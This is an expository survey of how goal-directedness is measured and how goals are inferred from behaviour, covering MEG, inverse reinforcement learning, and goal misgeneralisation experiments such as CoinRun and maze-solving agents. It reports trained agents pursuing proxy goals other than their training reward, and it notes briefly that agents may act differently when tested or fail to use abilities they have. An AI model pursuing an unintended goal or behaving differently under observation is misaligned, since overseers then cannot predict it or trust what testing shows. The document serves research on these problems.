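Here π is the system's real policy, *U* is the utility function that represents the candidate goal, and Π_U is the set of predicting policies just described. *D* is a decision, *s* is what the system knows when making the decision, and *n* is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well guessing predicts it.

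Take the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, with utilities of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision like this, each predicting policy gives an option a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its utility, where β again stands for reliability. The one that best predicts the mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time:

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}} = 0.8 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

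The average logarithm of the predicted probability of the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from its goal, so its average is 0 and its score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score falls quickly as the mouse becomes less reliable, so a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

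MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties:

- Multiplying every utility by the same number (other than zero) or adding the same number to all of them leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is never below 0 or above the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions. A system that moves at random scores 0, and one that follows the only best policy scores the maximum.
- A system scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect.

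A mouse that gets +2 and −2 should have the same goal as one that gets +1 and −1, because only the scale differs. If MacDermott and colleagues had fixed β at 1, the goal would have seemed to predict a perfectly reliable mouse much better with the larger numbers, with an average of −0.02 instead of −0.13. Choosing the best β for each utility function removes this effect.

But the number that multiplies the utilities can also be negative. Multiplying by −1 turns a mouse's love of cheese into an equally strong dislike without changing the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, the same as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that always running away is as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching the cheese. As a fix, they also suggest making the score negative if the system does worse than a random one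 would. The corrected version is better suited to an observer who wants to know what the mouse is after, and not just whether the cheese matters to it.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, since a longer task gives a system more opportunities to reveal its goal. One choice among four directions allows a score of up to 1.39, and ten such choices allow up to 13.9. A mouse that scores 5 in a large maze may therefore be less strongly directed at its goal than one that scores 0.69 in the two-way grid.

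### What changes the score

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent had to get from the top left corner to the top right, with a cliff between them and a wind that sometimes pushed it upwards. The best policy for reaching a single square scored 37.8. When reaching any one of two, three or four squares counted as success, the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. If a goal is easy to achieve, many policies achieve it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

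They also searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy, instead of using the one the agent's designers intended. The functions they found scored between 32 and 36 however many squares counted as success. The agent always headed for the nearest of these squares, so a narrower goal than the designers' fitted its behaviour better. When only one square counted as success, the search found an average score of 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the designers' utility function. This can happen because the search sometimes gets stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower limit on the best possible score.

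Even a little randomness greatly lowered the score for the designers' goal. An agent that usually made the best move, with a setting of 0.1 for random moves, scored only 2.4. This is probably because a random step near the cliff loses a lot of utility. The most random policy that does equally badly makes far more mistakes everywhere else, so it predicts the agent's sensible moves poorly. When the search could choose any utility function, the same agent scored 26.1. A low score for a goal may therefore reflect the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how weakly it pursues the goal.

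The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. If the cheese is on the left half the time, a mouse that always turns left correctly scores 0 for cheese. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the same mouse scores 0.37, almost twice as much as the mouse that follows the cheese 80% of the time. If the cheese is always on the left, it scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations, and suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might help. Moving the cheese, for example, helps the score distinguish a mouse that follows the cheese from one that always turns left, as it did with Bayes' rule.

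Interventions are also necessary for separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. If the mouse gets cheese only by ending up in the same square as the cheese, it can't score higher for getting cheese than for the final positions of the mouse and the cheese. This helps an observer who has to measure before the final outcome occurs, but it also means that a high score for a location doesn't show that the mouse cares about the location for its own sake.

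A last limitation is that MEG compares the goal only with guessing. The marble in the randomly tilted bowl always rolls to the lower side. If an observer treats the direction of each roll as a decision, and being on the lower side as the goal, the marble scores 0.69. This should not be taken to mean that it is as strongly directed at the lower side as a perfectly reliable mouse is at its cheese. "It rolls downhill" predicts the marble just as well as the goal does, but MEG leaves out such descriptions. Orseau and colleagues include them but leave out guessing. An observer could reasonably require a goal to predict behaviour better than both guessing and a description of this kind.

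### Four difficult cases

Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure on four variations of a maze with a mouse and cheese. Three of them remove the cheese, replace the mouse with a stone, or replace the cheese with a black hole. These illustrate their objection that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. The fourth has two mice that respond to each other, and they use it to argue that the calculations become unmanageable when agents influence each other.

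If the maze has no cheese, every policy gets the same utility. The set of predicting policies contains only random movement, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score possible in that maze. This is a problem only if someone takes the score to mean that the mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as the amount of evidence that some behaviour provides, and behaviour in a maze without cheese provides none. The observer can add cheese and measure again.

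The stone can't move, so it has only one option, and the maximum score is ln 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure may already handle this case, but it does so only if the observer describes the stone correctly. Suppose the observer lists three options: moving to the cheese, staying put and moving away. The stone always stays put. If it is assumed to avoid cheese, the best prediction gives equal probability to staying put and moving away, so the stone scores ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41 as a cheese-avoider. The mistake is in the list of options, and correcting it requires knowing that stones can't move.

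The black hole is supposed to be a harder case because the mouse's moves do have effects, since it can go left or right and pass through different squares before it falls in. But the proof that the score is 0 relies on every policy having the same expected utility, and that is true here if only ending up in the hole matters. The measure therefore handles this case as it handles the missing cheese, although Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on what counts as affecting the utility function. If the observer instead gives more utility to falling in from the left, the mouse might get a positive score, but for a different goal.

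A proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which they have applied to language models, might also resolve all three cases. They estimate what a system is capable of, then compare what it does with the best it could have done. As Rajcic and Søgaard say, this should help because a stone is capable of very little.

The two mice are a more serious problem. Each smells the cheese, observes the other's decision and moves at the same moment as the other. If each decision depends on the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, and MacDermott and colleagues define MEG only for diagrams without loops. The loop is partly an artefact, since neither mouse can react to a move the other hasn't made yet. The observer can remove it by dividing time into short steps, so that each mouse responds to what the other did a moment earlier. If one mouse also follows a fixed rule, the observer can treat it as part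 of the maze and score the other as before.

A remaining difficulty is that the second mouse may not follow a fixed rule. When it sees the first mouse walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether that mouse has a poor sense of smell or is trying to mislead it. The first mouse may be reasoning about the second in turn, and an observer has to consider all these possibilities. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to several agents and proposes a model of how people tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another. The problem may therefore be manageable when there are only a few agents and options. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and MEG has no ready solution to this.

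### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that people who look for goals will always find some.

That last claim is too strong. A mouse that moves at random scores 0 for cheese, even if the observer hopes to find a goal. Orseau and colleagues classified the triangle that ran in circles as a device, although they had started by treating agent and device as equally likely. But the claim is true of an observer who can pick the goal after seeing the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for performing its own actions if the set of utility functions is broad enough. A score is much more informative if the observer names the candidate goal in advance and describes it by its outcomes, such as getting the cheese, rather than by the movements that lead to them.

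An observer has to decide which outcome to consider, how finely to describe it and where to watch the mouse, and all of these choices affect the result. But observers who make the same choices will calculate the same number. The measure is no more subjective than the speed of a car, which also depends on whether it is measured relative to the road or to another car.

The comparison with speed is imperfect, because a formula converts a speed relative to the road into a speed relative to another car, but no one has a formula for converting a mouse's score for cheese in one maze into its score for food in another. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as something to work towards. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that no single number currently measures how goal-directed a mouse is. But that doesn't mean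 it is subjective how well a particular goal predicts what the mouse does in a particular set of mazes.

They concede much of this. They don't consider the existing measures fundamentally misguided, and would accept them as practical tools if researchers stated the assumptions behind them and used them only where those assumptions were reasonable. They would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence, without trying to define or detect goals. This would provide more varied behaviour than a two-armed maze. But a system persists in reaching some outcome, so to detect persistence, an observer must still name a candidate outcome and check whether the system keeps returning to it.

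## Why different goals can fit the same behaviour

Moving the cheese shows whether a mouse wants cheese or likes turning left, but some goals can't be told apart with any amount of data. Machine learning researchers have worked out which goals these are, and the answer depends on what the observer assumes about the system.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem and characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They hoped inverse reinforcement learning would help machines learn skills from demonstrations and help scientists find out what a natural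 system is optimising.

Consider a maze with three places in a row: a nest, a junction and some cheese. At each step, a mouse can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place, and the run ends when it reaches the cheese. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9. If the cheese is worth 10 and nothing else matters, running straight there from the nest is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, whereas waiting one step first is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This reward function therefore fits a mouse that always runs straight to the cheese.

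A reward of 5 or 1,000 for the cheese fits equally well. So does a reward of zero everywhere. In general, a policy π is optimal if no other act *a* is ever worth more than the act π chooses:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and act } a$$

Here *Q* is the expected total reward if the system takes an act and then follows π, with later rewards counting for less. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero, so the condition holds for any behaviour. In a task that never ends, any constant reward has the same effect.

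An observer could exclude the zero reward by requiring the mouse's policy to be strictly better than the alternatives, but a reward of 0.001 for the cheese would still fit. A better solution is to assume that the mouse chooses better options more often, but not always. A mouse with nothing to gain should then move at random, so this mouse's non-random movement is evidence against the zero reward.

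### Potential shaping

Some ties remain even then. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change, called *potential shaping*, never alters which policy is best. Suppose the nest and the junction each have a potential of 10 and the cheese has a potential of 0.

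| Move | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the nest or at the junction | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Moving between the nest and the junction | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Moving from the junction to the cheese | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The new reward function describes a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. It dislikes being in the maze, and the cheese happens to be where the run ends. Running straight there is now worth −1 instead of 9, and waiting for a step first is worth −1.9 instead of 8.1. Both totals have fallen by 10, the potential of the nest. The same is true of every other plan, because each potential the mouse gains on entering a place cancels when it leaves:

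$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The mouse can't choose its starting state *s*₀, so subtracting the same number from every plan's total reward doesn't affect its choices. Ng and Russell proved this with Daishi Harada in 1999. They also proved that no other addition to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment and for every original reward.

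How much an observer can recover depends on how the agent chooses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that economists and machine learning researchers have long used the same model of choice under different names. As in the earlier models of noisy choice, an act's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, here *Q*. Rearranging the model's equations gives

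$$r(s, a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,E[V(s')]$$

where *r* is the reward for an act and *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*. The observer can learn π by watching, but *V* could be any function, since every choice of *V* gives a reward function that produces the same policy. Any two of these reward functions differ by potential shaping.

Behaviour therefore determines the reward only up to potential shaping, and even that requires strong assumptions. The observer has to know the agent's whole policy, how each act changes the state, the value of γ and how random the agent's choices are. The agent's choices must also follow the model exactly. A perfectly rational mouse reveals even less, because it would run straight to the cheese whether the cheese was worth 5 or 1,000.

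The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Reward functions that differ only by potential shaping would lead to the same routes, so nobody needs to choose between them.

But the ambiguity matters if the observer wants to predict what the mouse will do when the maze changes. If somebody adds an exit without cheese next to the nest, a mouse that dislikes being in the maze should leave by it, while a mouse that wants cheese should ignore it. The two reward functions would remain equivalent if the second gave leaving without cheese a reward of −10, as the shaping formula requires, but an observer who had recovered only the second function from the old maze would have no reason to include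 that penalty.

### Agents that may be bad at getting what they want

So far the mouse has been good at getting what it wants. Real animals and people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out how they plan as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the connection between rewards and behaviour a *planner*. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy, and the observer looks for a pair that returns the policy π that the system actually follows:

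$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function fits the agent's policy π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation can't help. They also argue that the problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function, as scientists generally prefer simple theories.

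They first describe three odd pairs that fit any policy:

- **A competent pursuer.** The reward is 1 for whatever the mouse actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the act with the highest reward. If the mouse gets lost, getting lost is what it wanted.
- **A perfect avoider.** The reward is −1 for whatever the mouse actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the act with the lowest reward.
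- **An indifferent system.** The reward is always 0, and the planner returns π regardless.

Given a program that produces π, each of the three odd pairs takes only a few more lines of code. No pair that fits π can be much simpler than π itself, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces π. The three odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

The next step in the argument applies to the true pair of rewards and planner, whatever it is. Suppose a mouse likes cheese but overestimates the length of corridors, and so often settles for seeds nearby. If we reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans, we get a mouse that dislikes cheese and seeds, reliably picks what it dislikes most, and still overestimates the length of corridors. This mouse behaves identically, and describing it takes little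 more than two extra minus signs. So we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from the opposite.

The final premise is that the true pair is considerably more complex than the three odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it informally. A realistic account of human planning has to specify each bias in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any particular account adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating what people want from the mistakes they make, although people have tried for a very long time.

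This matters to anyone who wants to help the mouse. Suppose the mouse gains 1 unit from getting what it wants and loses 1 from getting the opposite. Giving it cheese when it dislikes cheese, or withholding cheese when it likes it, produces a shortfall of 2 units compared with the right choice. Tossing a coin reduces the expected shortfall to 1 unit, whichever the mouse prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, if the reward function could be anything, no strategy can guarantee a shortfall of less than half the worst possible one.

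### Can simplicity be rescued?

Some critics think the final premise is mistaken, because a description can give more information than the behaviour does without being longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. "It wants cheese and takes the shortest path" states what the mouse wants, and may also be the shortest way to describe what it does in a million mazes. If so, each of the three odd pairs would have to contain this description plus something extra, which would make it slightly longer than the true pair.

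A slight difference in program length could be enough to favour one pair over another. Under the Solomonoff prior, ten extra bits make a pair about 1,000 times less likely, and no later evidence can change those odds if the pairs always predict the same behaviour. But a difference this small depends on the programming language. In a language where planners minimise by default, the perfect avoider would be the shorter program. I don't see why an observer's conclusion about a mouse should depend on which language they use.

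Another objection is that similar reasoning would undermine physics. Somebody could propose that the universe began completely empty, and that its only law is a program that lists everything that happens afterwards. This fits all the data, but few people would conclude that physicists can't discover laws. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either of them, whereas two accounts of a mouse that make the same predictions can still have different implications for whether giving it cheese would be kind.

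Armstrong and Mindermann think the solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as rational or which goals are likely. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, it seems reasonable to assume that mice are not perfect avoiders, because an animal that consistently did the opposite of what it wanted would survive only if it wanted things that were consistently bad for it. Dennett could reject the perfect avoider more directly, since he attributes to a system the desires that would make its behaviour rational.

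An observer who rules out perfect avoiders must still account for more ordinary mistakes. If a mouse takes nearby seeds instead of distant cheese nine times in ten, it may prefer seeds or it may misjudge the distance. An observer who assumes that the mouse's errors are random would conclude that the seeds are worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units more to it, after allowing for effort. But if the mouse consistently misjudges the distance, the observer has interpreted that mistake as a preference.

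Considering how a species evolved might not be enough to avoid mistakes like this. Behaviour that looks irrational in the laboratory may have been a sensible way to use limited brainpower where the species evolved, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anybody could apply this idea in practice. They also point out that humans don't have the same goals as evolution. Mice don't either, since they may drink sweetened water that contains no calories. Looking at the brain might not be enough either. In an online exchange with Armstrong, a commenter took his view to be that even a perfect model of a brain would help only if we also had a way to infer preferences and biases from it.

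### How beliefs and goals trade off

A short calculation shows how beliefs and goals can offset each other when a mouse turns left. Suppose it gives probability *b* to the cheese being on the left, values cheese at *u* and values being in the left arm at *v*. The advantage of going left is then

$$b\,u - (1-b)\,u + v = (2b - 1)\,u + v$$

Very different combinations of beliefs and values can give the same advantage. For each of the four mice below, the advantage is 0.8 when the mouse can't see the cheese. If the mice choose according to the model that Kang describes, each goes left 69% of the time.

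| The mouse | *b* | *u* | *v* | Goes left after seeing cheese on the left | Goes left after seeing cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cheese a little and is fairly sure it is on the left | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Likes cheese a lot but is unsure where it is | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| Dislikes cheese and thinks it is on the right | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Doesn't care about cheese but likes the left arm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |

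The observer can distinguish all four mice by showing them where the cheese is, which sets *b* to 1 or 0. But this also assumes that a mouse that sees cheese in an arm believes there is cheese there. If the third mouse mistakes real cheese for wax, it may like cheese after all and be avoiding wax.

### Information missing from the record

The agent may also know something that the observer's records leave out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else.

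If the records omit blood pressure, someone using a standard method might conclude that B is better for all patients and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. But the records are equally consistent with the doctors making no mistakes. Anyone who accepted the first explanation and gave every patient B would mistreat those with low blood pressure. Similarly, a mouse that sometimes turns away from cheese for no apparent reason may have smelled a cat.

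Benac and colleagues assume that the decision-makers are close to optimal, and ask how much missing information this would require. Their method first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded choices. It then keeps that function fixed and adjusts the rewards separately for each patient, by the smallest amounts that make the choices look close to optimal. Without a penalty on their size, the adjustments could encode everything the doctor did and so explain any behaviour.

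They tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and data from intensive care. The adjustments it found were larger when more information was missing, and leaving out unimportant details made little difference. The method doesn't recover the missing information, and it can't show that the doctors were competent, because it assumes they were.

Rawat and Rust explain that an agent trying to get as much reward as possible usually has just one best act in each state, so its choices in that state shouldn't vary. In their standard model, economists attribute any variation to things the agent knows and the observer doesn't. Machine learning researchers often assume instead that the agent gets extra reward for being unpredictable. Kang's proof implies that no record of states and acts can distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same choices with the same probabilities.

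### When the goal is known but the choice is not

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that always takes the action it expects to be best. The observer knows the agent's utility function and has watched it in an environment where it is right about the effects of each available action. They call such an agent *grounded* in that environment.

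In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which I will call a pill and an injection. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. As things stand, the injection works for 60% of patients and the pill for 40%, so the AI prescribes the injection. Some patients then start taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The AI's choice for them depends on how it thinks blood pressure affects the treatments, and at least two models fit everything it has learned:

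| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with the drug, first model | What works with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| 2 | Poor | Injection | Neither | Pill |
| 3 | Poor | Pill | Injection | Pill |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | Injection | Pill |

In the first model, the injection works for 80% of patients who take the drug and the pill for only 20%. In the second, the pill works for 80% and the injection for 40%. The AI will prescribe the injection if it has learned the first model and the pill if it has learned the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which one it has learned, because the models make the same predictions about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was good anyway, and differ only about patients the AI has never treated when their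 blood pressure was good.

The observer can still calculate limits on what the AI might believe. The 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good will respond as before, and all of them respond to the injection. None, some or all of the other 60% might respond to it, so the AI could expect the injection to work for between 40% and 100% of patients on the drug. Only half of those with good blood pressure respond to the pill, so its range is 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

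An observer can rule out an act if the best the agent could expect from it is worse than the least it could expect from some other act. If the agent has no further information about the patient, this means that

$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) > P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

where *d\** is the act to rule out, *d* is the alternative, *z* is the condition that the change imposes and *Y* = 1 means success. Suppose 80% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with and responded at the same rates. The injection would then work for at least 80% of patients on the drug, and the pill for at most 40% + 20% = 60%, so the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't prescribe the pill. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever no pair of acts meets their condition, the observer can't rule out any act. The new situation therefore has to resemble enough of what the observer has already seen.

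Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any act, however much data they have. The same is true if the agent pursues an unknown utility function that may have nothing to do with the one the observer measures.

The same difficulty arises with a mouse that has always found cheese in the left arm of a maze, under a lamp. If somebody moves the lamp to the right arm, an observer who is certain that the mouse wants cheese still can't predict where it will look first without knowing whether it expects cheese in the left arm or under the lamp.

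### What narrows the possibilities

Watching a system in several environments removes some of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, which shows that an observer can resolve much of the ambiguity for an optimal agent by watching the agent in enough environments with different rules. Adding an exit to the mouse's maze is a small example of such a change. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent in several environments where it is grounded lets an observer set tighter limits on what it might do in a new one.

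However, the agent needs time to learn about each environment. And once an observer has watched the AI treat patients who take the second drug, the observer no longer has to predict how it will treat them. Using more environments also doesn't help distinguish a competent pursuer from a perfect avoider, because the two act alike in all of them.

Well-chosen interventions can be more efficient, as moving the cheese was. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies an observer who interacts with the agent, such as a ranger trying to deter a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park half the time. One poacher values the north at 3 without a patrol and −1 with one, which averages 1. Another values it at 1 either way. If both value the south at 0, they will go north equally often, and the ranger can't tell them apart by watching longer. If the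 ranger starts patrolling the north every day, the first poacher will mostly go south, but the second will carry on as before.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, in some games, no amount of data from one fixed strategy is enough for the observer to be confident of choosing a good strategy later. They also give a method for choosing informative strategies when the agent follows the usual model of noisy choice and its rewards depend on known features. The method's guaranteed limit on the loss from choosing a worse strategy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of interactions. The observer must be able to intervene safely, and the results may mislead if the agent acts differently when tested.

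An observer can also add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a limit on how far each of several imperfect agents falls short of the best possible result. Suppose a mouse could get cheese on every run but gets it on only half of them, and the observer knows that the mouse falls short by at most 1 unit of reward per run on average. The cheese can then be worth at most 2 units.

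Observing more agents can rule out more reward functions, and Kim and colleagues prove that enough variety among the agents can sometimes make up for not having a good one. But a constant reward can never be ruled out, because every policy is optimal under it. The observer also needs another source for the limits on how far each agent falls short of optimal, and setting a limit too low could rule out the true reward function.

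Potential shaping leaves an ambiguity that economists sometimes resolve by fixing the reward for one act in every state. Kang presents a result of this kind by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In the three-place maze, an observer could assume that staying still always has a reward of 0. This excludes the mouse that dislikes being in the maze, which gets −1 for each step it stays there, and leaves the mouse that wants cheese. But the observer has only assumed that the mouse doesn't mind being in the maze.

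## What tests on trained artificial agents have shown

Trained artificial agents are in some ways easier to test than mice. Their developers know which reward they used in training, and can change the environment and run an identical copy of the agent in each version. They can also examine the agent's internals to check whether they fit the goal inferred from its behaviour. Knowing the reward gives the observer a specific guess about the agent's goal to test, but the agent may have a different goal, because training favours any behaviour that earns the reward, whatever goal that behaviour serves.

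### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When they put the coin in other places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

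In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that kept falling into pits would also score badly, but we could infer little about its goal from that.

An agent that only wants to run right will still hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how many by working out how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. The trained agent hit the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reported that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, an observer could easily have taken 59% as a sign that the agent liked coins. Even the small difference between the two agents might only mean that the trained one was better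 at avoiding monsters and lava.

Heading for "the end of the level" could also mean two things: heading for the wall there, or moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to see whether the agent would stop at it. It ran straight through in all 114 cases, so its goal seems to have been to move right.

Looking inside the agent would have suggested something else. The agent had an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming and is used to train the actor. The critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have predicted that it would stay at the wall. An internal state that appears to record what an agent values is good evidence about its goal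 only if that state guides what the agent does.

### What changes the goal an agent learns

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. This habit was more persistent than the coin agent's. The mouse kept relying on location even when the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, until that region was quite large.

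In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the mouse had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Nothing in its training had separated colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong.

In another experiment, an agent kept pursuing a means to its reward beyond the point where it helped. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

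Langosco and colleagues then applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. The method gave a simulated mouse that reliably went to the cheese's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. It gave a probability of 0.07 to a mouse that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The method can therefore detect goal-directed behaviour even when the goal isn't the one the designers intended. However, the mazes were small, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

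*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that track the location of cheese in a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Editing these channels could send the mouse to a chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one channel gave an average path probability of 0.647, a measure of how readily the mouse goes to the chosen square, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking it. The channel edits are stronger evidence than a correlation between the channels and the cheese's location, because they changed where the mouse went.

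### Recognising a goal-directed policy without knowing the goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directed policies in general. They compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen: somebody could have picked it at random from all possible policies, or picked a reward function at random and found a near-optimal policy for it. They define goal-directedness as the ratio

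$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimised for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{picked at random})}$$

If optimised and non-optimised policies are equally common and the classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of being optimised, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version compares policies optimised for rewards in only a few states, which require planning further ahead, with policies optimised for rewards in many states.

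Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue to whether a policy had been optimised was how often it stayed in the same state. Optimised policies did so less often, and tended to move to states from which they could reach more of the other states. These are features of the policy's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that goal-directed systems differ internally from other systems.

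Researchers trained versions of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on worked maths problems, with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), on ten random tokens, or on only one. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell these versions apart. It also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems, and placed the ten-token versions between the one-token and every-token versions.

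The analogy between sparse feedback and sparse reward is weak, because a model that gets feedback on fewer tokens doesn't obviously have to plan further ahead. The classifier may have learned to recognise how the model was trained, which wouldn't show whether the model has a goal.

### Unwilling or unable?

A language model that does a task badly may be incapable of doing better, or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by testing the necessary abilities one at a time. They then calculate how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compare this with what it does:

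$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

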